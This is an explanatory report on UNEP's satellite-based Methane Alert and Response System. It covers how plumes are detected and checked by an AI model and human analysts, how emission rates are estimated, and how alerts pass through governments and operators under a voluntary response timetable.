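# UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System and Its Unanswered Alerts

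## What the alert system is and why it was built

The Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) is a free service of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Analysts at UNEP's International Methane Emissions Observatory (IMEO) search satellite data for plumes of methane, the main component of natural gas, and trace each plume to its source. They then alert the government of that country and, in some cases, the company or public body that runs the facility. By June 2026, IMEO had issued more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries (UNEP, 2026). According to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026), IMEO had confirmed reductions at 46 large sources in 13 countries as of November. Recipients have no legal duty to answer an alert, and only about 12% of alerts received a reply in 2025.

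### Why methane matters in the near term

Methane contributes more to global warming than any other gas from human activity except carbon dioxide. UNEP put methane's share of today's warming at a quarter or more in *UN announces satellite system to track methane emissions from space*, the 2022 press release that introduced MARS, and at about a third in its recent documents. The argument for acting quickly depends more on how the gas behaves over time than on its exact share.

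Over twenty years, a tonne of methane warms the climate more than 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. But it lasts only 10 to 12 years in the atmosphere, according to the European Commission's *International Methane Emissions Observatory launched to boost action on powerful climate-warming gas* (2021). That lifespan is an average; a little over a third of any release remains after that time, and less than a tenth after thirty years. Much of the carbon dioxide from a power station stays for centuries. If methane emissions fall, the amount in the air starts to fall within years, and warming slows. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, called methane cuts "our emergency brake to slow warming" at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026.

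Methane cuts do not replace cuts in carbon dioxide, which determine how warm the planet eventually gets. But the climate scientists Konstantin Weber, Reto Knutti and Cyril Brunner wrote in Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) that reaching net-zero carbon dioxide will not keep peak warming well below 2°C without stringent methane cuts.

Farming and waste account for about 60% of the methane that people release, and fossil fuels for most of the rest. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that fossil fuel operations emit 124 million tonnes a year: 45 million from oil, 43 million from coal and 36 million from natural gas. It saw no sign that the total fell in 2025. It also estimates that existing technology could prevent about 70% of these emissions, including more than 35 million tonnes at no net cost, because the captured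 gas would be worth more than the equipment and its upkeep. No comparable saving is available from cattle or rice fields, which is one reason UNEP started with oil and gas.

### Why a few large leaks are worth chasing

A super-emitter is a source of methane large enough for satellites to detect. The threshold is roughly 100 kilograms an hour, or 2.4 tonnes a day, though many of the sources that MARS finds are far larger. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) lists 19 cases from the preceding year in which emissions fell or stopped after an alert. Together, the sources had been releasing about 52 tonnes an hour, an average of 2.7 tonnes each. UNEP calculated that a day of emissions at the combined rate had the same near-term effect on the climate as driving 24,000 cars for a year.

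If those 19 sources had emitted methane continuously for a year, they would have released about 455,000 tonnes, or more than half a percent of the IEA's estimate for the global oil and gas industry. This is an upper limit because some of the events were brief (one in Libya lasted about four hours).

Each of these places also has an owner, and the methane often escapes because of a single fault, such as a corroded pipeline, a failed valve, or a flare that the wind has blown out and that no longer burns off unwanted gas. Some repairs are trivial. "We are quite literally talking about screwing bolts tighter in some cases," Andersen said in a 2024 UNEP statement on the system's record. Fixing a super-emitter may take one maintenance crew, whereas reducing emissions from livestock means changing the practice of millions of farmers.

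The IEA estimates that oil and gas methane emissions would have been about 6 million tonnes, or around 7%, lower in 2025 if every country had dealt promptly with the events that MARS detected. That is a large reduction from a small number of sites, but most of the industry's methane would remain. Many leaks are too small to see from orbit, and finding them takes instruments on the ground or in aircraft.

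### Two voluntary commitments

When UNEP designed MARS, governments and companies had already made promises about methane, and the system was supposed to help them keep those promises.

The European Union and the United States launched the Global Methane Pledge at the COP26 climate conference in November 2021. Under the European Commission and United States' *Global Methane Pledge* (2021), participants agree to take voluntary actions towards cutting the world's methane emissions by 30% between 2020 and 2030. The target is collective, so no country owes a particular share. "You're not pledging that you're going to get X percentage," John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, told ministers, in remarks published in World Oil's *COP26* (2021). The collective target made the Pledge easy to join, and 159 countries and the EU now take part, though China does not. It also means that a participant does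 not break the Pledge by failing to fix a leak. According to *Getting back on track to reduce methane emissions* (2026), a research summary from IIASA, a systems analysis institute in Austria, countries would cut methane by only 11% over the decade even if they fully carried out their present plans.

The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0), which began in November 2020, is a voluntary reporting scheme for companies. Members agree to replace estimates based on generic figures for each type of equipment with measurements from their own sites. Reporting has five levels. At the fifth, a company must measure emissions from individual equipment and from whole sites, then reconcile the two. In November 2026, EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026) reported that the scheme had 164 member companies, which accounted for about 43% of world oil and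 gas production. IMEO sends members MARS alerts about their facilities directly.

OGMP 2.0 has improved what companies know about their own emissions, but its totals are hard to reconcile with other evidence. Members reported 2.5 million tonnes of methane in 2025, about 3% of the IEA's estimate for oil and gas worldwide, although they have a stake in about 42% of production. UNEP acknowledges a substantial gap between the reports and scientists' field measurements. Part of this gap may have an innocent explanation, since members own a high proportion of offshore platforms, which emit less than onshore sites. Still, a gap this large is a good reason for someone outside the industry to check company reports, and UNEP listed such checks among the purposes of MARS from the beginning.

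### From an observatory to an alert service

UNEP launched IMEO, with the EU's support, at the G20 summit on 31 October 2021, the eve of COP26. The observatory had a budget of €100 million over five years, funded by governments and philanthropies. It accepts no money from industry, to protect its independence. Its first task was to combine four kinds of information that rarely agreed: company reports through OGMP 2.0, scientific field studies, satellite observations and national emissions inventories. Kadri Simson, then the EU's energy commissioner, said at the launch that existing systems could not show precisely enough where methane was escaping, and that countries could act swiftly once they had better data.

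MARS applied that idea to individual leaks. UNEP announced the system on 11 November 2022 at COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, with initial funding from the European Commission, the US government, the Global Methane Hub and the Bezos Earth Fund. The alerts date from 2023. In a pilot phase that began that January, IMEO refined its procedures with governments and operators, and UNEP counts MARS as operational from 1 December 2023. Published accounts disagree about when the system began, and the IEA's 2026 guide for governments, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, gives 2022 on one page and 2023 on another.

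At first IMEO sent alerts only about oil and gas, although its analysts could see other sources. By the time of *An Eye on Methane 2025* they had recorded 10,847 plumes from oil and gas, 1,960 from coal and 1,809 from waste. In 2026 UNEP extended the alerts to coal mines and landfills. It planned to concentrate on repairable faults, such as an unlit flare or a broken gas-capture system. Landfill surfaces and mine ventilation shafts release methane continuously in normal operation, so UNEP planned quarterly updates for them instead of rapid alerts. In 2022 UNEP also named livestock and rice as later additions, but so far IMEO has only covered them in scientific studies.

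### Why anyone would act on an alert

UNEP divides the work of MARS into four steps: detection, notification, response and tracking. IMEO handles detection, notification and much of the tracking. It has no authority over the people responsible for the response, which means going to the site and stopping the leak. The design assumes they will want to act once they know.

The most obvious reason is money, since methane that escapes from a pipeline is gas the operator could have sold. Using the IEA's figure of 55 megajoules per kilogram and an assumed price of three dollars per million British thermal units, a leak of one tonne an hour wastes gas worth about $1.4 million a year. At the detection threshold of 100 kilograms an hour, the loss is nearer $140,000, and a difficult repair could cost more.

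UNEP also counts on publicity. IMEO publishes what it detects so that journalists, investors and campaigners can see which leaks continue. Kelly Levin of the Bezos Earth Fund predicted in 2022 that civil society would use the data to hold companies and governments to their promises. Andersen said in June 2026 that inaction is "a choice" rather than an oversight, now that satellites can show leaks in near real time.

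The financial argument raises the question of why operators have not already made the 35 million tonnes of savings that the IEA found at no net cost. UNEP would answer that operators often do not know about their leaks. Methane has no colour or smell, and a pipeline in a desert can leak for months before anyone walks past it. An alert could be enough if the operator does not know about the leak. But an email containing the coordinates changes very little if the operator already knows and has left the leak alone because the repair budget is empty or there is no pipeline to carry the recovered gas to a buyer.

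### What UNEP can and cannot do

UNEP cannot force governments to act on its alerts. The UN General Assembly (1972) created the agency through a resolution that left responsibility for protecting the environment "primarily with Governments" and required international programmes to respect the sovereign rights of states. The resolution told UNEP's governing council to promote cooperation, recommend policies, keep the world's environment under review and encourage the exchange of scientific knowledge. The agency has grown a great deal since then, but it still describes its work as science, policy support, coordination and advocacy. Its 193 member states, which include the governments that receive alerts, set its mandate and budget, and voluntary contributions pay for more than 95% of its operations.

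IMEO can observe a facility from space without asking permission to enter, and it can write to the government and publish the results. By October 2025 it had also trained nearly 2,000 people in almost 40 countries to use the data. It cannot inspect a site, order an operator to shut a well or fine anyone for ignoring an alert. Those powers belong to national authorities and, in some countries, to provinces or states.

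The IEA's guide, written with IMEO's help, sets out a non-binding timetable of 30 to 90 days for dealing with an alert, depending on urgency. It also advises governments to give their officials clear legal authority to make operators reply, provide information and reduce emissions. A government that ignores the advice faces no penalty from UNEP, which can only encourage recipients to investigate.

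## From a satellite image to a confirmed leak

UNEP relies on persuasion, so its alerts need to be right. A ministry that sends engineers to investigate a false alert may not send them again. IMEO therefore searches in several stages. Sensors with wide coverage find areas with unusually high methane, and satellites with finer resolution locate the source. An AI model scans new images for plumes, at least two experts check each candidate, and analysts match the plume to a facility and a likely operator.

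### How methane shows up in sunlight

Methane absorbs sunlight at certain shortwave infrared wavelengths. Satellites detect it by measuring sunlight that has passed through the air and reflected off the ground. If the light crosses a methane plume, less of it reaches the satellite at those wavelengths, and the size of the drop indicates how much methane is there.

Most of the images that IMEO processes come from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites and the American Landsat series, which map land for many purposes and record light in a few broad bands. Methane absorbs light in two of these bands, at about 1,610 and 2,190 nanometres, and dims the second more, so a plume changes the ratio between them. As Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (2025), analysts also compare the new image with an earlier one of the same place. This removes most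 permanent features of the ground, such as soil that is dark at 2,190 nanometres. However, changes to the surface between the two images, smoke, thin cloud and cloud shadows can all imitate a plume.

Other instruments, such as NASA's EMIT on the International Space Station, split the light into hundreds of narrow bands and so record methane's absorption pattern in much more detail. They can detect smaller leaks and cope better with dark or varied ground, but they also produce false signals. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) lists roads, solar panels, mountain ranges and desert dunes among the things that can resemble methane.

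Both methods need daylight, a clear sky and a bright surface. In the desert regions that Mateo-Garcia and colleagues studied, the ground reflected more than 25% of the light in the 2,190-nanometre band. Reflectance was about 15% in Venezuela and below 5% at sea, where only the largest plumes stand out from the noise.

This affects which countries receive alerts. Between January 2024 and February 2026, Sentinel-2 and Landsat images led to alerts for 1,374 plumes in Turkmenistan and seven in Russia. Yet the IEA estimates that Russia accounts for about 14.5% of the world's methane from oil and gas production and Turkmenistan for 2.9%. Turkmenistan may have more very large leaks, but much of its land is also bright, dry and free of cloud, which makes plumes easier to detect. A country that receives few alerts may therefore be hard to observe rather than low in emissions.

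### Searching in two stages

The main wide-area sensor is TROPOMI, on Europe's Sentinel-5P satellite. It covers most of the globe every day, but its pixels are several kilometres across. IMEO uses such sensors to find regions where methane stays high and to detect single plumes of more than about 10 tonnes an hour. SRON, the Dutch space research institute, analyses the TROPOMI data and passes the plumes it finds to UNEP.

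A pixel that size can contain dozens of wells, so the second stage uses satellites with pixels of roughly 30 metres, which can separate one facility from the next. Sentinel-2 and Landsat together pass over a site about every two days, but they have difficulty detecting leaks much smaller than a tonne an hour. Italy's PRISMA and Germany's EnMAP are more sensitive, but they only observe places on request. Weather satellites are much less sensitive, but some observe the same region almost constantly, so IMEO can sometimes tell when a very large leak began and ended.

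MARS combines data from 35 satellites. It uses 17 to send alerts and the other 18 for historical records, some of which go back to 1982. The overlap between satellites proved useful in mid-2025, when controllers lost contact with MethaneSAT, a satellite built to measure methane, and UNEP reported no interruption to the alerts.

Each morning, IMEO checks every new Sentinel-2 and Landsat image of the more than 3,800 sites on its list, without waiting for TROPOMI to find a hotspot. Its analysts built the list from TROPOMI hotspots, databases of oil and gas infrastructure, earlier detections and published research. A leak at an unlisted site could still escape notice, but EMIT makes this less likely because IMEO searches the whole of each EMIT image, an area about 75 kilometres across.

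### What the AI model can do

IMEO processed more than 200,000 satellite images in the first eight months of 2025. Labeling one by hand can take an analyst five minutes. At that pace, labeling them all would have taken more than 16,000 hours.

*AI for operational methane emitter monitoring* (Vaughan et al., 2024) introduced MARS-S2L, a model that does the first scan of Sentinel-2 and Landsat images. The model is a U-Net, a common type of neural network. It takes in the new image, a clear earlier image of the same site, a cloud map, and the wind direction and speed. It then estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a plume. If at least 100 connected pixels score above a chosen threshold, the model flags the image for an analyst.

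Real plumes are rare, which makes such a model hard to train. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues had 87,929 images, of which only 5,534 contained a plume. To make up for the shortage, they inserted simulated plumes into clear images, adjusted to the wind on the day. They then tested a later version of the model on all 43,529 of their images from 2024, which they had not used in training. These images covered 1,289 sites, and analysts had confirmed 1,813 plumes in them.

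| Test on 2024 images | Plumes found | Plume-free images wrongly flagged | Flagged images with a real plume |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 79% | 7% | 33% |
| Sites absent from the training data | 78% | 8% | 13% |
| All sites, stricter threshold | 58% | 1% | 69% |

The last column looks worse than the others because so few images contain a plume. Across all sites, the model found about 1,400 real plumes, but it also raised about 3,000 false alarms by flagging 7% of the nearly 42,000 images without one. At the new sites, the model was almost as good at recognising a plume, but only 1.4% of the images contained one, so false alarms outnumbered correct detections by nearly seven to one.

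A stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms but misses many more plumes, so IMEO prefers to catch the plumes and have its staff discard the false alarms. Even with this checking, the model saves work, because analysts would have to look through 22 times as many images to find 500 plumes without it. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say that five analysts can now do work that would otherwise need dozens.

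The team measured the 79% against plumes that analysts had found in the same images, so a leak that left no visible trace did not count as a miss. Test releases are a better guide to what the model misses. In 2021 and 2022, researchers from Stanford University released methane at measured rates as satellites passed overhead. MARS-S2L detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour, but only five of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour. It raised no alarm when the researchers released nothing.

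Human analysts face a similar limit. They have a 90% chance of spotting a plume in a Sentinel-2 image when the source emits about 2.5 tonnes of methane an hour, and in a Landsat image when it emits about 2.2 tonnes. Only the most sensitive instruments can detect a source at the usual super-emitter threshold of 100 kilograms an hour. The satellites that do most of the routine monitoring will often miss a leak ten times that size.

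IMEO uses a separate model for EMIT, PRISMA and EnMAP. Růžička and colleagues tested it on 200 full EMIT images containing 311 plumes. An older method, which flags any spot where the methane signal exceeds a fixed level, found 225 of the plumes but raised 79,273 false alarms. The new model, which averages the output of five neural networks, found 207 plumes and raised 1,501 false alarms. In its first eleven months of use, it helped analysts confirm 2,851 plumes, 834 of which led to alerts.

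### What the experts check

Most of the AI models' detections are wrong, but governments don't receive them unreviewed. At least two remote-sensing experts review each detection, and a different analyst must confirm it before IMEO sends an alert.

The reviewers look at an ordinary colour photograph of the site, the infrared data, maps of pipelines and wells, and images from other dates. Wind direction is one of their best clues. A real plume should stretch downwind from a piece of equipment and point another way when the wind changes, whereas a road or a patch of unusual soil stays where it is.

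The IEA tells officials in its guide for governments that MARS detections are "very rarely wrong". It gives no error rate and wrote the guide with IMEO's help, so the statement is an informed assurance rather than an independent test. The absence of false alarms in the Stanford experiments supports it, but those experiments included only six images without a release.

In October 2026, the Politico article *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) reported a more impressive figure. It said a study in *Nature* had found that satellites detected leaks with 92% to 100% accuracy on clear days. The article does not explain what "accuracy" means. It might be the share of leaks that the satellites found, the share of detections that were real, or the share of all images that the analysts classified correctly.

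These measures can give very different results. By the last one, MARS-S2L was also 92% accurate in its 2024 test, although two-thirds of its alarms were false. A model that never flagged anything would have scored 96%, because nearly all the images showed no methane plume. The range in the press report therefore doesn't show how likely a particular MARS alert is to be correct. It also leaves out cloudy days, when a satellite may detect nothing.

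### Estimating how much gas is escaping

A satellite image shows how much methane is in the air at one moment, while an alert gives a rate in tonnes per hour. To get from one to the other, analysts need to know how quickly the wind is carrying the gas away. The usual formula, which Gorroño, Guanter and colleagues set out in *Framework for uncertainty characterization and prognostic estimation* (2025), is:

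Q = U × M / L

Q is the emission rate and U is the effective wind speed. M is the mass of methane in the plume above the normal background level, and L is the length of the plume.

Suppose a plume is 2,000 metres long and contains 1,000 kilograms of excess methane, and the effective wind speed is 2 metres per second. The wind takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to carry gas from one end of the plume to the other. The source must have released the 1,000 kilograms in about that time, so its emission rate is about 1 kilogram per second, or 3.6 tonnes an hour.

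Any error in the wind speed changes the estimated emission rate by the same proportion. If the wind speed was off by up to 50%, the true value was between 1 and 3 metres per second, and the source was emitting between 1.8 and 5.4 tonnes an hour. Even the lower rate amounts to 43 tonnes a day, but the difference could affect how quickly a government responds, because the IEA recommends the fastest timetable for any event above 5 tonnes an hour.

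Errors in wind speed estimates are common because sites rarely have an instrument to measure it. Analysts usually take the wind speed at 10 metres above the ground from a weather model, which may miss a gust or a lull at the moment the satellite passes. They then convert it to an effective speed using a formula based on simulated plumes. The conversion accounts for turbulence and for the outer parts of the plume that are too faint to detect.

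Random noise adds little error to the mass estimate, since errors in individual pixels mostly cancel out across a large plume. A mistake about the background level matters more because it shifts every pixel in the same direction. Analysts also rely partly on judgement to draw the plume's outline. They normally take the length, L, to be the square root of the area inside the outline, so a tighter outline reduces both L and the mass, M, and the two effects partly offset each other.

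Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues (2024), in *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*, measured the combined errors. They released methane 82 times as satellites passed overhead and asked six teams to estimate the amounts without knowing the true figures. According to a summary by OGCI, a group of large oil companies, 55% of the estimates were within 50% of the metered value.

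An alert gives the emission rate with its uncertainty, and the rate is best read as an indication of scale. Engineers can still use it to narrow their search for the source. The IEA suggests that operators work out in advance how much each piece of equipment could emit, so that when an alert arrives they can start with the equipment that could produce a leak of roughly that size.

### Finding the facility and its operator

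To find a plume's source, analysts lay it over detailed photographs and databases of oil and gas facilities. The IEA says the source usually lies inside the plume's outline or within 100 metres of its edge. That may narrow the search enough to identify a compressor station or a well pad.

Identifying the facility's operator is harder. There is no complete, current global database of oil and gas ownership, and facilities change hands often. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say this is why IMEO cannot fully automate its alerts. The alert therefore names only a "potential operator" and asks the recipient to check it. The IEA warns that the name "may not always be accurate", and advises officials to try other companies nearby if the first one says the facility is not theirs.

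The IEA found that some authorities lack reliable information about their own oil and gas industry, even though companies generally need government permission to produce. This can keep a government from quickly correcting a wrong name. The IEA recommends that these authorities require companies to report each facility's location and the name of its manager, and to update the records after any change. Without such records, an alert can go to the wrong recipient even when its coordinates are exact.

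### From 14,638 plumes to 4,058

UNEP's 2025 report counted 14,638 plumes on its public platform, of which 10,847 came from oil and gas. UNEP had sent alerts about 4,058. IMEO's analysts had removed false alarms before the count, so even the plumes without alerts, almost three-quarters of the total, were confirmed.

Alerts still covered only oil and gas at the time, which explains 3,791 of the plumes without one. The other 6,789 were oil and gas plumes. UNEP does not divide these by cause, but IMEO's procedures suggest two main reasons. IMEO sends an alert only if the detection is recent and analysts can connect it to a facility. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) gives the target as 15 days from the observation. Many of the plumes on the platform are much older than that, because analysts also search archives for a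 site's history.

Older plumes probably account for most of the gap, since IMEO now sends alerts about most of the oil and gas plumes it finds. UNEP's figures for 2025 show 3,022 new oil and gas plumes and 2,203 plumes with alerts, or about 73%, compared with 24% for all earlier years together. The 2025 percentage is approximate because some of that year's alerts may concern plumes from the end of 2024.

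A plume without an alert may also come from a source that the government already knows about. At the Kamil oil field in Yemen, EMIT first detected methane in August 2022. Analysts then found 130 more plumes at the site in older Sentinel-2 and Landsat images. After Yemen appointed a focal point in December 2024, IMEO sent an alert summarising the whole case.

By March 2026, the count had passed 20,000 plumes across all sectors, and IMEO had notified governments of more than 5,600 from oil and gas. The plumes in those notifications came from just over 1,500 sources, so there are far fewer places to visit than plumes.

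### Whether doubt about the data excuses silence

The expert review makes it unlikely that an alert describes a leak that never happened, which would be a good reason to ignore it. The replies so far support this. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues report that governments and operators have explained the emissions at more than 170 sources. Most of the plumes came from short events that the operator had permission for, including planned work and emergency releases. Recipients who found nothing may have been less likely to reply, but this many explanations would be hard to account for if the satellites were detecting leaks that didn't exist.

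Anyone who suspects an alert is wrong can check it, because the satellite images are public and IMEO has released MARS-S2L and the data behind it. Few ministries have the staff to repeat the analysis, but an operator can compare the time on the alert with its own maintenance records. An inspection that finds no leak does not prove the alert was wrong, since the leak may have stopped before anyone arrived.

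Doubt about the emission rate is much more reasonable, because the estimates are often wrong by more than half. But it has little bearing on whether to investigate, since an engineer would need to find the leak at either 1.8 or 5.4 tonnes an hour. The uncertainty matters more when a government has 50 alerts and one inspection team, and has to decide where to send the team first.

The operator's name is the part of an alert most open to challenge. Someone who thinks an alert is mistaken can answer it as easily as someone who has fixed the leak. A company has no duty to repair another company's valve, and no way to do so, but it can say this in one line, and the government can then look for the right company. Under the IEA's guide, an operator that searches and finds no source should describe how it looked and why it found nothing.

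## How an alert reaches a government and an operator

Suppose that the plume in the wind-speed example, which analysts put at 3.6 tonnes an hour, came from a compressor station, where machinery pushes gas along a pipeline. IMEO emails the government, usually between 24 hours and seven days after the satellite detected the plume, according to the IEA. That is well within the 15-day target that Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues give. The station is losing about 86 tonnes of methane a day, so it would release about 1,200 tonnes more if the alert were sent on day 15 rather than the first day, assuming the recipient acted equally fast in both cases.

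### What the alert contains

A short report comes with the email. In the sample in the IEA's guide, a table lists each source's identification number, coordinates, potential operator and probable type of equipment, such as a transmission pipeline. It also gives the local time of each detection. The satellite images appear below the table, each with an estimated emission rate. For the compressor station, the caption might read 3.6 ± 1.8 tonnes an hour.

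The coordinates have five decimal places, which corresponds to about a metre on the ground. The satellite images are much coarser than that, so an engineer can use the coordinates to find the right part of the site but not the right valve.

The report also gives the number of plumes that IMEO has already found at the site, and a rating of how often satellites have seen the site emitting over the past six months. IMEO calls a source "sporadic" if methane showed up in no more than 20% of good-quality observations, "frequent" between 20% and 80%, and "persistent" above 80%. A constant leak close to the detection limit could still get a low rating, because satellites would miss it on many passes.

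IMEO asks the recipient to acknowledge the alert, check the operator's name and share anything already known about the cause. It also supplies a feedback form that includes a question about whether the operator knew of the emissions before the alert arrived. The answers would help test the assumption that operators leave leaks unrepaired because they don't know about them, but IMEO keeps the completed forms confidential.

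### Why IMEO moved from plumes to sources

IMEO originally sent alerts about individual plumes. A pipeline that leaked for a month could produce a new alert whenever a satellite had a clear view, so an official might have to work out that several sets of coordinates referred to the same leak.

In 2025, IMEO began to group plumes by source. UNEP wanted focal points to see where the methane was coming from and how often, so they could choose which sites to deal with first and follow each one over time. Grouping also makes the workload look more manageable, because IMEO's alerts have covered nearly four plumes per source, and one visit may be enough to explain all of a site's plumes.

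If IMEO finds emissions from more than one facility in a country at about the same time, it may combine them in a single email alert.

### Who receives it

IMEO sends the alert to the government's focal point, if there is one. In October 2025, UNEP listed focal points in 25 countries, including Algeria, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Turkmenistan and the United States. Russia, Iran and Venezuela were not on the list. Four Argentine provinces and two US states, Colorado and New Mexico, also had focal points. By early 2026 the IEA counted 24 countries and nine subnational governments.

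Subnational focal points are useful where a province or state regulates the industry. The Argentine province of Neuquén requires companies to get a permit before they vent gas (release it without burning it), so an alert sent there reaches a government that can check whether the operator had permission.

If the government has not nominated anyone, IMEO writes to the country's permanent representative to UNEP, a diplomat who is often the ambassador to Kenya, where UNEP has its headquarters. The diplomat has to forward the alert to the capital, someone there has to find the right ministry, and the ministry has to contact the operator. The IEA says UNEP shares the report "with the hope" that it will reach a suitable government body. Some countries may not have a permanent representative either, since UNEP's *MARS Frequently Asked Questions* adds the condition "if appointed" to its description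 of the role.

During the 2023 pilot, IMEO sent alerts only to governments where it already had a contact. Since early 2024 it has alerted the others through diplomatic channels. This reaches more countries, but the people who receive these alerts may know nothing about gas pipelines. Governments with a focal point reply far more often.

After IMEO has contacted the government, companies that belong to OGMP 2.0 also receive alerts directly, including those that own a share of a facility but do not run it. A part-owner may not be able to order a repair, but it can ask the operator what went wrong.

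Other companies can ask IMEO to send them alerts. If they don't, they depend on the government to pass them on. In a country with no focal point, the compressor station's operator might hear about its leak only if an embassy in Nairobi forwards an email.

### When the focal point works for the oil company

The IEA reports that many governments have chosen a focal point inside the national oil company. This can save time because someone there may already know who manages a compressor station and how to phone its control room, while a ministry official might spend days looking for the number.

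The person responsible for checking the operator's explanation may also work for the operator. If the company wants to postpone an expensive repair, its employee has little incentive to object or to tell IMEO. A different problem arises when the leak is at a private company's site, because the national oil company may be that company's partner or competitor and may have no power to demand an answer from it.

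IMEO can still check from space whether the methane has stopped, but not whether the company has fixed the underlying fault. A second focal point at a regulator could check that on the ground. It would also fit the IEA's advice that at least one focal point should be able to make operators reply. The IEA also suggests emergency authorities, such as civil protection agencies, because they already have staff and procedures for urgent incidents.

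### Thirty days before publication

IMEO publishes its detections on the Eye on Methane platform after 30 days, including plumes for which it sent no alert. Where it did send an alert, the platform shows whether the government or operator has provided feedback, but not the completed form.

The delay gives analysts time to check the data and recipients time to investigate before the leak becomes public. UNEP originally planned a longer delay, which its *MARS Infographic* (2022) gave as 45 to 75 days after detection.

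UNEP counts the 30 days before publication from the detection, while the IEA counts them from the alert. If IMEO sends the alert a week after the detection, the recipient has 23 days before publication by UNEP's count and 30 by the IEA's.

### The five-step procedure

In May 2026, the IEA and IMEO published a procedure for governments that receive an alert. The focal point assigns the alert to a "lead official", who manages the case until the government has reported back to IMEO. The time allowed for each step depends on how urgent the leak is.

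| Step | Who is responsible | Level 1 (urgent) | Level 2 (fast) | Level 3 (regular) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assign the alert, set its level and open a case file | Focal point and lead official | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| 2. Confirm the operator and notify it | Lead official | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| 3. Find the source, repair it or plan a repair, and return the feedback form | Operator | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
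| 4. Check the form and follow up | Lead official | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 5. Record the event and report to IMEO | Lead official | 8 days | 16 days | 24 days |
| Total | | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |

The level depends on the emission rate and on whether IMEO has detected earlier plumes at the same place. Any leak above 5 tonnes an hour is Level 1. For smaller leaks, the IEA's decision tree probably means that a repeat detection raises the case by one level. A leak of between 1.5 and 5 tonnes an hour would then move from Level 2 to Level 1, and a leak below 1.5 tonnes an hour from Level 3 to Level 2. This reading fits the IEA's statement that the largest and most frequently detected sources should have the highest priority.

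The IEA based the thresholds on the events that MARS had detected since 2023. A quarter were above 5 tonnes an hour, half were between 1.5 and 5, and a quarter were below 1.5. A "regular" leak is small only compared with other leaks that satellites can see. One of 1.4 tonnes an hour is still 14 times the usual threshold for a super-emitter. Governments can set different thresholds or consider other risks, such as how close the site is to homes. A country that receives few alerts could treat them all as urgent.

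In step 3, the operator first checks its maintenance logs and control-room data. If these don't explain the plume, it should send people to the site, with gas detectors or infrared cameras if it has them. It should also work out why the leak happened and whether it could happen elsewhere. If the release was planned, the IEA expects the company to justify it and explain why it did not reduce the emissions.

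The lead official then checks that the form is complete and the explanation adequate. If the operator found no source or has no plan to deal with one, the official may ask for more information or arrange an inspection. In one case in Neuquén, inspectors found that a company had vented gas without burning it, which contradicted the company's initial reports.

### The same leak as a first detection and as a repeat

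On this reading of the decision tree, the compressor station's leak of 3.6 tonnes an hour is Level 2 if IMEO has never seen a plume there, and Level 1 if it has. The table shows the deadline for each action, counted in days from the day the focal point receives the alert.

| Action | First detection (Level 2) | Repeat detection (Level 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Official opens a case file | Day 2 | Day 1 |
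| Official notifies the operator | Day 4 | Day 2 |
| Operator identifies the source | Day 14 | Day 7 |
| Operator returns the feedback form | Day 24 | Day 12 |
| Official finishes checking the form | Day 30 | Day 15 |
| Official finishes any inspection or other follow-up | Day 44 | Day 22 |
| Official adds the event to the national database | Day 52 | Day 26 |
| Official reports to IMEO | Day 60 | Day 30 |

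If the leak continued at the same rate until the feedback form was due, the station would release about 2,070 tonnes of methane after a first alert and 1,040 tonnes after a repeat. The repair can come later than the form. The IEA would like operators to fix the leak within the 30, 60 or 90 days, but accepts a plan with a timetable if the work is too complex or dangerous. An operator could return a complete form on day 24, schedule the repair for a shutdown six months later and still follow the procedure.

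The uncertainty in the emission rate can also change the level of a first detection, which would be Level 1 at 5.4 tonnes an hour, the top of the estimated range. A repeat detection would be Level 1 at any rate in the range.

A continuing leak will often become a repeat detection anyway. In clear weather, Sentinel-2 or Landsat may find a second plume before the operator returns its form. The next alert would then count the first plume as an earlier detection. But if both plumes appear in the same alert, the official might still treat the case as new. The IEA's sample alert lists one source with two new plumes and zero earlier ones.

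A government can also follow the timetable and still look unresponsive, because under Level 2 its report to IMEO is due on day 60, about a month after IMEO publishes the detection. It can avoid this by sending its first findings early. IMEO counts a reply as a response only if it contains information about the event, so an acknowledgement alone would not be enough.

### Where the alert can stop

All of these deadlines are voluntary. UNEP says that discretion over whether and when to act "rests entirely with the relevant government and/or operator". Unless national law is stricter, the case of the compressor station could stall at any of the following points without anyone breaking a rule:

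- Before step 1, the country has no focal point and its embassy does not forward the email.
- In step 1, the focal point reads the alert but does not assign it to anyone.
- In step 2, the company named in the alert says the station belongs to someone else, and the official looks no further.
- In step 3, the operator ignores the official's message, or finds the leak and keeps postponing the repair.
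- In step 4, the official accepts a poor explanation, perhaps because the ministry has no vehicle or gas-detecting camera for an inspection.
- In step 5, the operator has repaired the leak but nobody tells IMEO.

If the case stalls in step 5, the methane has stopped but the alert still looks unanswered. IMEO may later notice that the plume has gone, but it would not know whether someone had made a repair or the station had shut down temporarily.

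If an operator fails to return the form and has no good reason, the IEA tells officials they may use enforcement powers against it. This only helps if national law provides such powers, so the IEA advises governments to give focal points legal authority over operators. It suggests that a government could adopt the whole procedure as a regulation under its existing oil and gas laws. The government could also require companies to name a contact for satellite alerts and prepare a response plan.

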